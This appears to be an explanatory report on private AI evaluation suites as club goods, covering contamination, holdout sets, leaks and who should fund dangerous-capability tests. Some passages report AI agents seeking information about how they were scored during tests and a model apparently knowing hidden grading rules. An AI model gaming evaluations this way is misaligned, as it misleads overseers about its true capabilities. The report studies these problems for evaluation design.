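# Private AI evaluation suites as club goods, and who should pay for them

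## What is a private evaluation suite, and what is a club good?

A private evaluation suite is a set of tests for artificial intelligence (AI) models whose owner keeps some or all of the tasks, answers and scoring rules unpublished. Many such suites test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or mount a major cyberattack. In economics, a club good is something a group can share while excluding outsiders. The usual example is a swimming pool with a members' gate. The economist James Buchanan set out the theory of club goods in 1965, and it applies to private suites because their owners can also control who uses them. Funding a suite is harder than funding a pool, however, because a good test also protects people who never use it.

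### What the tests consist of

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes an evaluation as giving an AI system an input and applying grading logic to its output. Each test, called a task, has defined inputs and criteria for success. In the simplest tasks, the input is a prompt, such as a question about laboratory technique, and the grader compares the model's response with an answer key. Tasks for agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, also include an environment, such as a walled-off computer with files and programs on it, and the score usually depends on the state in which the agent leaves that environment. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent has to repair a login system that accepts empty passwords, and automated tests then check that the system rejects them.

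The scoring rule can be code, a second model applying written criteria, or a human expert. Code is fast and cheap but can mark down a correct answer that takes an unexpected form. Experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. Anthropic also advises task writers to prepare a reference solution, a known answer that passes every check, to prove that the task can be solved. A suite is a collection of tasks that test particular capabilities or behaviors. The owner of a private suite therefore has to guard the prompts, the scoring rules and the reference solutions. Someone who obtains only the reference solutions may still be able to spoil the test.

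A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods for weapons and cyberattack risks. Automated assessments run a fixed set of tasks at scale with little supervision. One consists of 322 questions, written by virologists with doctorates, about the practical knowledge needed to work in a virology laboratory. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model, for example by testing how well it plans new experiments. Human uplift trials compare the performance of people with and without access to the model, and treat the difference as evidence of what the model adds to the risk. The economics of sharing applies most directly to automated assessments, because an evaluator can put the same questions to the next model at little extra cost,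 while red-teaming and uplift trials need experts' or volunteers' time for every run.

These tests matter because developers, the companies and groups that train AI models, tie decisions to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an example from G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, whose framework sets one threshold at a model that enables a person with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. For cyberattacks, G42 plans to start with openly available benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and then assess whether a model can break into examples of secured targets in a safe setting.

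A score's validity is the degree to which it reflects the capability it is meant to measure. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task shows a model can do at least that much, but that a failure establishes far less. For example, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common type of software weakness) in one benchmark. When other testers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A valid test therefore requires skilled people and enough access to the model, as well as good tasks.

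Evaluators, the organizations that build or run the tests, include developers' own teams, the nonprofit METR, which tests what AI agents can do, commercial testing firms, and government institutes. One such institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the center asked for comments on draft guidance and said that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance on running automated tests, but not on building them. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and Casper, 2026), developers increasingly rely on outside evaluators before they release a model, but often give them limited access, information and time.

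### Contamination and holdout sets

Models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. Contamination occurs when that text includes test tasks, their answers or close variants. A model can then score well by remembering, and its score overstates what it can do. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes a score as the sum of the model's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. Contamination affects the bias, so running the test more often reduces the noise but does not correct for contamination. The paper points to documented cases in leading models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

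The usual defense is a holdout set, the part of a test that the evaluator keeps from the developers whose models it tests. NIST began a program of this kind in July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency keeps its test data where model developers cannot reach it and supplies common metrics and scoring. The program starts with quantum science, genomics and video for public safety rather than dangerous capabilities, but the arrangement is the same.

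"Private" and "held out" differ slightly in meaning. A suite that a developer writes for its own use may be entirely private, since no outsider ever sees it, but it has no holdout set if the company under test has all the answers. An outside evaluator's suite can be partly public and still have a holdout set, if the evaluator publishes some sample tasks to show what the test is like and withholds the rest. In either case, the protection lasts only until there is a leak, which happens when withheld content reaches a developer or the public by any route.

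### Four kinds of good

Economists sort goods into four kinds by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival when one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable when its owner can keep non-payers from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates rivalry by contrasting a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, with a symphony, which any number can enjoy. It illustrates excludability by contrasting land, which an owner can fence, with a streetlight, which shines on the neighbors whether or not they helped pay for it.

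| | Rival | Not rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a sandwich | Club good: a members' swimming pool, until it gets crowded |
| **Not excludable** | Common resource: fish in the sea | Public good: a streetlight |

The modern theory began with private goods and public goods, the top left and bottom right corners of the table. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson described a "collective consumption good", which everybody enjoys in common without reducing anybody else's enjoyment. His definition covered rivalry but not excludability. Desmarais-Tremblay shows in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* that Richard Musgrave, a specialist in public finance, first defined public goods by both properties in 1969. The two-by-two table first appeared in 1973, in a book Musgrave wrote with Peggy Musgrave.

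A good's place in the table can change. Radio broadcasts were once a standard example of a public good because anyone with a receiver could tune in, but digital technology has made it possible to exclude people who don't pay. Excludability also depends on the cost of keeping people out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that cars would hardly be excludable if locks were very expensive or the police stopped pursuing thieves. Whether a good is public doesn't depend on who supplies it, so a private company can produce a public good and a government can run a club.

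People can free-ride on a good that is not excludable, meaning they can enjoy it while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose that two neighbors would each value a radio station at 100 and that it costs 150 to set up. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If one pays the whole bill, that neighbor loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each neighbor does better by not paying, whatever the other does. If the other contributes, not paying brings a gain of 100 instead of 25, and if the other does not, it avoids a loss of 50. So neither contributes and the station is not built, even though it would be worth 200 to them together.

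Samuelson thought this ruled out voluntary payment. He wrote that it was in the "selfish interest of each person to give false signals" about how much they wanted a shared good, and concluded that governments had to step in. Buchanan disagreed. In *James Buchanan*, a history of the idea of club goods, Marciano (2021) traces the dispute to group size. Buchanan accepted that people in a large group treat everyone else's behavior as fixed and decline to pay. But he thought that in a small group each person can see that others will react, which makes bargaining and cooperation possible. He wanted economists to study the arrangements that people in such groups actually make.

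### Buchanan's theory of clubs

One such arrangement is the club. In *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), Buchanan called a theory of clubs one of the missing links between purely private and purely public goods. The best number of sharers for a purely private good is one person or one family, while any number of people can share a purely public good because an extra user takes nothing from the rest. Buchanan studied the goods in between, for which the best number of sharers has to be worked out. He observed that people on low and middle incomes tend to organize shared swimming facilities, while the rich have their own pools.

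The theory is based on two effects of admitting another member. The first is that the cost is shared among more people. Suppose a swimming pool costs $100,000 a year to run, however many people use it. Ten members pay $10,000 each, and an eleventh saves each of them about $909. A hundred members pay $1,000 each, and one more saves each of them less than $10. The second effect is crowding. The first few members may not get in each other's way and may even enjoy the company, but after some point every newcomer makes the swimming worse. A club is at its best size when the saving that one more member brings to each of the others equals the harm from the extra crowding. Admitting people beyond that size leaves the existing members worse off.

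The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) says that members must decide how big a pool to build and how many people to admit, and that each decision depends on the other. A larger pool can hold more swimmers before it feels crowded, and it also costs more, which is a reason to recruit more people to share the bill. Buchanan solved for pool size and membership together.

His simplest version assumes that members have the same tastes and budgets, make full use of the good and pay equal fees, and that keeping outsiders away costs nothing. Later economists relaxed most of these strong assumptions, for instance by charging for each visit so that frequent users pay more. The assumption that exclusion is cheap is harder to relax, because a club that cannot keep non-payers out cannot collect its fees. Crowding is also essential, because if an excludable good never gets crowded, as with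 a film on pay television, turning away anyone who would enjoy it is a pure waste. In this report, a club good therefore means one that is excludable and, up to some number of users, not rival.

### Why a private suite is an awkward case

A published test is close to a pure public good, at least when it first appears. Anyone can download the tasks, and one person's copy takes nothing from another's. An owner who keeps the tasks private can decide whose models are tested and charge a fee, as a swimming club does. If that were the only difference, Buchanan's theory would largely settle who pays.

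But people run the tests to learn about a model, and what they learn also affects people without access to the suite. If a private suite reveals that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and the developer delays the release or adds protections, everyone whom the pathogen might have reached is safer. Almost none of them will have paid, and no one can exclude them from the benefit. Economists call this an externality, which is a harm or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the transaction. Factory smoke is the standard harmful example. In *Which Goods Should Be Public*, a 1968 chapter that Econlib reproduces, Buchanan gives inoculation as a beneficial example. It protects the person who gets it and, to some degree, everyone else who might have caught the disease from that person.

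Esposito and Zhang model how this affects investment in tests. Society does best by spending on a test's validity until another dollar spent yields only a dollar of benefit to everyone. A private producer collects only a fraction of that benefit, labeled α, and so stops spending earlier. Suppose a new set of tasks would be worth $10 million to the world and cost $3 million to write. A producer who can recover only a fifth of the value would take in $2 million and would not write it. The producer spends too little whenever α is below one, but the size of the gap depends on how much of the benefit goes to people the producer can charge.

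Unlike a swimming pool, a private suite can benefit people outside the club. People outside a pool get nothing from it, and they can apply to join if they want to swim. The owner of a private suite can charge developers that want their models tested, but has no way to charge everyone else whom a valid result protects. The owner also can't let them all see the tasks, because a test that everyone has seen no longer measures what it was built to measure.

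## Why are the tasks withheld, and does withholding them work?

Evaluators withhold tasks to prevent contamination and because some tasks are hazardous. A task is hazardous if it contains information that would help an attacker even without an AI model. Withholding protects a test fairly well against memorized answers, but less well against developers who train their models on similar tasks.

### Contamination and hazard

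Suppose a test asks why a certain step in growing a dangerous virus often fails. The question is sensitive as well as the answer, because a reader can learn from the question alone which step matters and that people get stuck there. An evaluator can mix such questions with many harmless ones so that a reader cannot easily tell which are which, but some questions would be unsafe to publish in any mixture.

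The two reasons call for keeping different people out. Preventing contamination means keeping the tasks out of developers' training data, so it does no harm if a curious student reads them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends fairly light measures for published tests, such as passwords and canary strings. A canary string is a unique run of characters placed in a file so that developers can find the file and remove it from their training data. It does nothing to prevent misuse, because an attacker can still read the file. Preventing misuse means keeping the tasks from anyone who might act on the information. A developer's biosecurity staff may be safe readers in that respect, even though showing them the tasks could spoil the test.

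How long a task must stay secret also depends on why it is withheld. Once an evaluator retires a test, contamination no longer matters, and publishing the old tasks lets other researchers check past results. But a hazardous task must stay secret for as long as an attacker could learn from it.

Evaluators don't have to withhold everything to deal with contamination, either. The FACTS Grounding leaderboard, which tests whether models stick to the documents they are given, publishes half of its questions. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that comparing a model's scores on the two halves can show whether it trained on the public half. The owner of a hazardous biology test has to divide the material by sensitivity instead, and can release it in tiers.

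### How much contamination inflates scores

The most direct way to measure contamination is to write a fresh test that matches a published one and compare the scores. In 2024 researchers did this for GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), accuracy was up to 13% lower on the unpublished copy for some popular models, including Mistral's. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes and colleagues (2024) rebuilt part of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They checked in four ways that the new questions were indistinguishable from the old ones, then used the difference in scores to measure how much the scores of 20 models were inflated.

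More recent studies have found that models can recite parts of the tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from open-source projects, and for a time most leading developers reported scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI described an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task. All three models could reproduce the reference solution or the exact wording of some tasks. Google's model recited details of one solution, including line numbers, when given only the task's identification code.

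OpenAI also audited 138 of the problems that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many had grading tests that required details missing from the task description, which made remembering the project more useful. One test required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for. While working on that problem, GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that a later version had such a setting. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

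Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, estimated how much having seen the answers raises models' scores on tests of bug fixing. They counted a task as contaminated if the fix was in the public code at the model's training cutoff and the model could exactly complete unusual snippets of the project's code from their beginnings, a sign that it had trained on that code. Removing these tasks cut the success rates of the top ten entries by more than 20% on problems of medium difficulty. The effect shrank from 40% for models from 2023 to 5% for models from 2025, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models rely less on memory.

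The improvement is not universal. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four recent base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet trained further to act as assistants. They gave each model a question from one of 20 benchmarks and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions, and copied a typo, "examble". DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of the problems.

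Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average score, counting every question it had reproduced as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without relying on memorized answers. But it misses any question that a model memorized and did not recite.

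There is also evidence that contamination matters less for comparing models than these numbers suggest. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested 47 public models on questions in their original wording and in paraphrase. A model should do about equally well on both unless it has memorized the test, in which case it should do better on the original. They checked this method on 74 models that other researchers had trained in known ways, most of them on test questions. Training on the original questions gave models an advantage of about 19 percentage points on the original wording. But the public models ranked almost identically on the original and paraphrased questions, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

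Contamination had raised the models' scores by similar amounts, which left their order intact. Xiao and Cheng estimate that some models would need an unfair advantage of about 16 points before the ranking changed much. The models they tested date mostly from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generations, and ERNIE's unusually large loss shows that contamination can raise one model's score much more than the others'. Contamination does not affect every public test. *GIM* (2026), which has both public and private questions, reports a correlation of about 0.97 between scores on the two parts across 47 model configurations. No model did suspiciously well on the public part, which may be partly because the test was new.

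A dangerous-capability evaluation must measure how capable a model is, not just rank it correctly against rivals, because developers' safety frameworks base decisions on capability thresholds. An inflated score can lead a developer to add costly protections that the model does not need. A leak could also cause false reassurance if a developer trained its model to refuse or fail the leaked tasks.

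Evaluators could correct for the overlap between a model's training data and each test if developers published figures for it. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that most models come with no such figures, and outsiders cannot calculate them without the training data. An evaluator that wants a result unaffected by overlap therefore has to control access to the test.

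### How withheld tasks can still fail

An evaluator usually tests a closed model by sending questions to the developer's servers. The developer may promise not to store the questions, but the evaluator has to trust everyone who handles the data to keep that promise. Sculley and colleagues suggest treating a test as leaked once anyone sends it to a model over a network. By that rule, even a private test is clean only the first time an evaluator runs it on a developer's model.

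Leaks can also come from the test's own makers. Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Kaggle, report leaks on the platform, which Google owns and which runs machine learning competitions with test data hidden from contestants. In one earthquake prediction contest, a few teams found and took advantage of a research paper that described and graphed the secret data. In other contests, the order of the data or the timestamps on the files revealed answers.

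Models that act as agents can search for answers during the test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls this search-time contamination and notes that it inflates scores even on tests that were uncontaminated when built. Keeping the answers off the web removes the easiest way to find them. But in July 2026, agents under test sought information about how they were being scored, so an evaluator also has to protect its scoring rules from the model being tested.

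### Training on the test task

A model can gain an advantage on a test without being trained on any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the term "training on the test task" for practices that bring knowledge of a test into training. They don't regard these practices, which resemble studying from old exams, as misconduct. For example, a developer might add many multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores.

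Researchers compared 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing power by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model, or trained it a little further, on the same practice material. The older models improved a great deal, the newer ones improved little, and the gap disappeared. This suggests that the newer models' advantage came mainly from earlier training on similar material.

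Leaked questions could in theory have caused the same gap, so the researchers looked at ARC and HellaSwag, two tests where newer models had no special advantage. When they put the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. Memorization is unlikely to explain this, because the questions themselves had not changed. The newer models seem to have been better at the format.

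More recent agents show a similar weakness. Qin and colleagues ran two models on 89 familiar programming tasks and on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Part of such a drop can occur because the new versions are harder. Xiao and Cheng found that even clean models did about 21 points worse on HellaSwag after paraphrasing, which is why they measured every model against a clean one.

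Kimi-K3.1-Pro also seemed to have learned grading rules that the tasks don't state. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, without specifying how high or low each voice may go. When Qin and colleagues asked the model to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden grading tests check. An automated judge found signs of such knowledge in the model's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. This suggests that the model was exposed to the grading rules themselves, rather than only to similar tasks.

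Withholding test tasks can keep developers from seeing them in advance, but it can't stop developers from practicing on similar ones. If an evaluator publishes sample tasks, a developer can learn the format and write thousands more like them. Secrecy helps more when the hidden tasks are hard to predict, because developers then have more reason to improve their models broadly.

### A simulation of private benchmarks

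Practice on the test task is one reason a private test might not track real usefulness any better than a public one. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explored the question in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* with an agent-based simulation, a computer model in which simulated actors respond to one another. Six developers compete over 40 monthly rounds, and the other actors are an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of users. Language models decide for the developers, regulator and funders in some runs, and fixed rules do in others.

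In a study by Dave and colleagues, each developer's model has six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities, and each group of users weights them according to its own needs. The researchers measured the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs most resemble what the benchmark measures. When they replaced public benchmarks with private ones, the gap shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks. It widened on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap widened on all three in each of the ten runs with language models.

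The reason is that the private versions measured slightly different things. The simulation represents the ways a hidden test can differ from its public counterpart by changing a benchmark's weights when it goes private. In Clinical Reasoning, knowledge has 65% of the weight. But the benchmarks as a group give more weight to reasoning, so the developers have invested more in it. When the private version moves some weight from knowledge to reasoning, scores rise, although the models are no more useful to clinicians.

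As a simplified example, suppose a model scores 60 on reasoning and 40 on knowledge. If the public test weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, the model's overall score is 47. If the private test weights them equally, its score is 50, three points higher, even though users are exactly as satisfied as before. If the public test had instead weighted reasoning at 65%, the same change would have lowered the score from 53 to 50.

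Dave and colleagues confirmed this explanation by making the benchmarks private without changing their weights. The consistent pattern vanished, and any given benchmark widened in only 40–70% of runs. So the harm comes from a private test that measures the wrong mixture of abilities, and secrecy makes that flaw harder for outsiders to notice.

The figure of three in 13 is weak evidence about real benchmarks, because the researchers chose the weights by hand and the simulation calculates user satisfaction from assumptions about what people need. When they included a test of specialist knowledge from the start, the clinical and legal benchmarks never widened in the runs with fixed rules. They also left out developers' internal tests for dangerous capabilities, and they write that the simulation "predicts no real market". It does show how a private test could mislead people even if nobody cheated.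 Evaluators could look for the same problem by checking whether their public and private tasks measure the same abilities.

### Alternatives to secrecy

One alternative is to replace the questions faster than models can learn them. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent news and papers, keeps the newest ones private and releases older ones. This limits how long each question has to stay secret and lets outsiders inspect past tests. But Sculley and colleagues note that a regularly renewed benchmark costs more to maintain, that many fields have no steady supply of new material, and that changing the questions can change the difficulty, so scores from different months may not be comparable.

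Software can also write new questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested this approach by asking three leading models to guess missing parts of questions, which is easier for a model that has memorized them. The models guessed right much less often on the new questions than on existing benchmarks, though patterns in some of the new questions may have helped them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* instead proposes publishing tests in a form that people can use for evaluation but models cannot learn from.

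Sculley and colleagues favor live competitions, in which every contestant faces new tasks at the same time. In the Konwinski Prize, contestants submit models that then stay frozen for three months while the organizers collect new software problems to test them on. Because the models are frozen before the problems exist, they can't have trained on them. In other contests, Kaggle runs the submitted models on its own computers without network access, so the tasks never reach the contestants.

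These methods suit ordinary skills better than dangerous ones. Releasing retired questions would still give away hazardous content, and few experts can write new questions about biological weapons every month. Competitions also run on a fixed schedule, while a developer needs a result before each release. A closed competition would keep hazardous content private, but leading developers would have to hand their models to the organizer.

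Another approach, called train-before-test or tune-before-test, is to accept that developers will practice and give every model the same practice before comparing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Different benchmarks often ranked the models differently before the extra training. The training raised the average agreement between rankings from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical rankings, and improved agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

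*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) uses game theory to study how this affects developers. In its model, each developer decides how much effort to spend on a benchmark and earns more for a higher rank. The paper proves that ordinary benchmarks generally have no stable outcome in which every developer is content with its choice, because a developer just behind a rival can overtake it with a little more practice, which gives the rival a reason to respond. If the evaluator first trains every model on the task, further practice helps much less. Under certain conditions there is then exactly one stable outcome, in which nobody practices for the test and the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality. In a case study, after 3,000 steps of this shared training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking.

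To use this method, an evaluator needs suitable practice material and permission to fine-tune the model, which outside evaluators of closed models often lack. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples and models with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs no separate training data but still changes the model. Equal practice also may not cancel the advantage of a model that has memorized the test answers.

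Besides making comparisons fair, the extra training helps in testing for dangerous capabilities. If a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can train it further, so a test of the model as released may understate what they could achieve. But the evaluator would have to collect examples of the dangerous task and produce a model that is better at it, then keep both secret.

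## Which parts of a private suite are club goods?

The guarded tasks in a private suite and the full records of how a model handled them are club goods. A test run is closer to a private good. A published score and the safety that follows when someone acts on it are public goods. These differences affect funding because an evaluator can charge only for what it can withhold.

To classify each part, one has to ask whether its owner can keep people out and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, treat both properties as matters of degree, so some parts fall between two kinds. The nearest kinds are:

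| Part of the suite | Can the owner exclude people? | Does one use leave less for others? | Nearest kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-guarded tasks, answers and scoring rules | Yes | Very little, while they stay secret | Club good |
| Badly guarded tasks | Not in practice | Yes, if developers train on them | Common-pool resource |
| A run on a given model | Yes | Yes, it takes staff time and computing power | Private good |
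| Full transcripts | Yes, until someone publishes them | Very little, while they stay secret | Club good |
| Published headline score | No | No | Public good |
| Published design documents | No | No | Public good |
| Reduction in risk | No | No | Public good |

### Tasks and transcripts

An evaluator can keep its tasks on its own computers and decide whose models to test. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, describes its restrictions in *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. It shares its holdout sets with no outside body. It runs other private tasks for developers without giving them the solutions, and it forbids developers to train on any part of its tests.

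While such barriers hold, one user's access to a test barely reduces its value to the next. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work on dangerous pathogens, among its non-public benchmarks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's makers ran all 100 text-only questions from the test's July 2026 release. The same questions can still test the next model. Governments can also share tests. SecureBio (2026), which had already won a US government contract for biological evaluations, announced that it would supply the European Commission with existing tests, including one on virology.

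A transcript records every prompt, response and action in a run. Anyone who reads it learns the tasks, and in a biology test may also learn something hazardous. But the evaluator can limit access to a few trusted readers, who can all study the same transcript without interfering with each other. That makes it a club good, although the club has to be small. SecureBio reports only overall summary statistics, to keep developers from identifying particular tasks and training for them.

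### Runs

A run is a service, and most of what goes into it is rival. A week that a biologist or a computer spends on one model can't be spent on another. A multiple-choice test takes little staff and computer time, while testing an agent that works for hours takes more. The evaluator can refuse to do a run, and the developer of a closed model can refuse access. In these respects a run is closer to a private good, like a haircut, than to a club good, like a swimming pool, and the evaluator can charge for each one.

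Running the tasks on a closed model can also use up some of their secrecy. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare AI tests with the SAT, an American college admissions exam. Students are unlikely to spread many SAT questions because their memories are limited, whereas a developer's servers can record every question in an AI test.

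Some evaluators hold back their best questions for this reason. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark with both a "semi-private" and a fully held-out set. Testers gave OpenAI's o3 model only the semi-private questions. They could have used both sets if testing a model did not make the questions less useful for later tests.

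### Scores, design documents and safety

Once an evaluator publishes a score, anyone can read it and pass it on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that outside testing can help check developers' claims, inform purchases and increase public trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that policymakers need reliable ways to verify that companies comply with the rules. When a hospital uses a published score to choose a model, a regulator can still use the same score, and neither has to pay the evaluator.

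Readers also need to know what the score means. Truong and colleagues therefore separate a benchmark's content (its questions, answer keys and scoring rules) from its design (the ability it should measure and the evidence that it does). The SAT's owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Published design documents are a public good. An evaluator could keep them secret, but then outsiders would struggle to interpret its scores. However, some details of a test's method can help a developer prepare for it, and Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators may need to keep those details private as well.

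The reduction in risk is the purest public good in the table. If a pathogen is never released, people who didn't pay for the suite are protected too, and protecting one more person doesn't reduce anyone else's protection. But an evaluation reduces risk only if someone acts on the result. A valid and widely read score can still make nobody safer if the developer releases the model unchanged.

### When the guarding fails

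A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, is rival, but it is hard to keep people out. A badly guarded task set is a common-pool resource because its tasks can leak, and a developer that trains on them makes them less useful to everyone else.

Esposito and Zhang's model of how benchmarks lose value makes this more precise. It defines a task's power to tell models apart as φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where θ is the task's difficulty and c is the capability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because a task that every model solves, or every model fails, cannot separate them. The variable z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the task has become through leaks or practice. If z rises from 0 to 0.4, the task loses 40% of its power. A task also loses power as models improve, but that happens even if nobody uses it, so only the loss through z is rivalry.

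Suppose ten developers rely on a leaked test. A developer that trains on it gains 5 from a better score, but makes the test less valid, which is a loss of 1 for each of the ten. If only one developer trains on it, that developer has a net gain of 4. If all ten do, each gains 5 and loses 10. The biologist Garrett Hardin described the same problem in 1968, using herders who each add animals to an open pasture until they ruin it.

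Legal ownership doesn't prevent this. Hess and Ostrom describe how governments in many developing countries nationalized forests that local people had managed, then lacked the money and staff to guard them. The state legally owned the forests, but in practice they were open to anyone. An evaluator with strict contracts and no means of detecting a breach is in much the same position.

Leaks can be very hard to detect. METR sorts the tasks in one of its suites into four levels of privacy, the highest being "fully private". A contributor who wrote a task at that level points out in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR could hardly have known if the contributor had reused the task's ideas elsewhere or shared a solution. Hess and Ostrom's distinction between an artifact, such as a computer file, and the ideas in it explains the difficulty. An evaluator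 can restrict access to the file, but a developer needs only the idea to train on a close imitation.

Using a private suite seems to damage it less than leaking it does. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) warns that people who keep adjusting a model based on its holdout scores can easily end up fitting that holdout set. Yet *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites evidence that popular benchmarks remained useful despite years of heavy reuse. That evidence predates today's language models, and it concerns repeated scoring, which reveals much less than a leak of the answers.

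Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, gives a different reason for treating benchmarks as a commons: copying a dataset does not diminish it, but the labor of curating, documenting and hosting it is limited. That is true of most datasets, but a test becomes less useful if a copy ends up in a model's training data.

### Why benchmarks can also be public goods

Esposito and Zhang appear to reject the club-good description. They write that a well-designed benchmark is "non-excludable and non-rival once used as a public standard", because one research group can use it without preventing another from doing so. They add that the benefits go to researchers, regulators, businesses and the public, while the organization that builds the benchmark bears the cost.

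The condition "once used as a public standard" resolves most of the conflict, because people can use a test as a standard without seeing its tasks. A regulator can cite a model's score on a pathogen test, and a company can refuse to buy models that score above some level, without reading the questions. Both rely on the score and an accepted understanding of what it means, which are public goods. The tasks can remain a club good. Esposito and Zhang themselves recommend "protected live item pools" with open procedures around them, which is possible only if the tasks can be withheld.

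There is still disagreement about tests whose tasks are public. Any number of groups can download such a test, so in that sense it is non-rival, but by Esposito and Zhang's own formula it loses value as developers learn to predict it. It starts as a public good and becomes more like a common-pool resource as developers train on it.

Who could pay for a suite depends on whether any part of it is excludable. If every part were non-excludable, an evaluator would have nothing to sell and would depend on taxpayers, donors or its own resources. If it can withhold the tasks, it can charge for their use and cover part of its costs. Investment is likely to be too low in either case, because even when an evaluator can charge fees, they don't capture the value that a published score has for everyone else.

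### Three hard cases

Developers sometimes let an evaluator test an unreleased model on condition that the result stays secret. The score is then a club good, because only a few people have access to it and one person's use doesn't leave less for the others. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model's capabilities, and they refer to the model by a codename. METR shares its tasks more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of this work, so it guards some scores more closely than the tasks behind them.

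METR warns its staff not to confirm that they lack access to something, because even a truthful denial can reveal a secret. If staff denied having access to some models, people could draw conclusions when they declined to comment on another.

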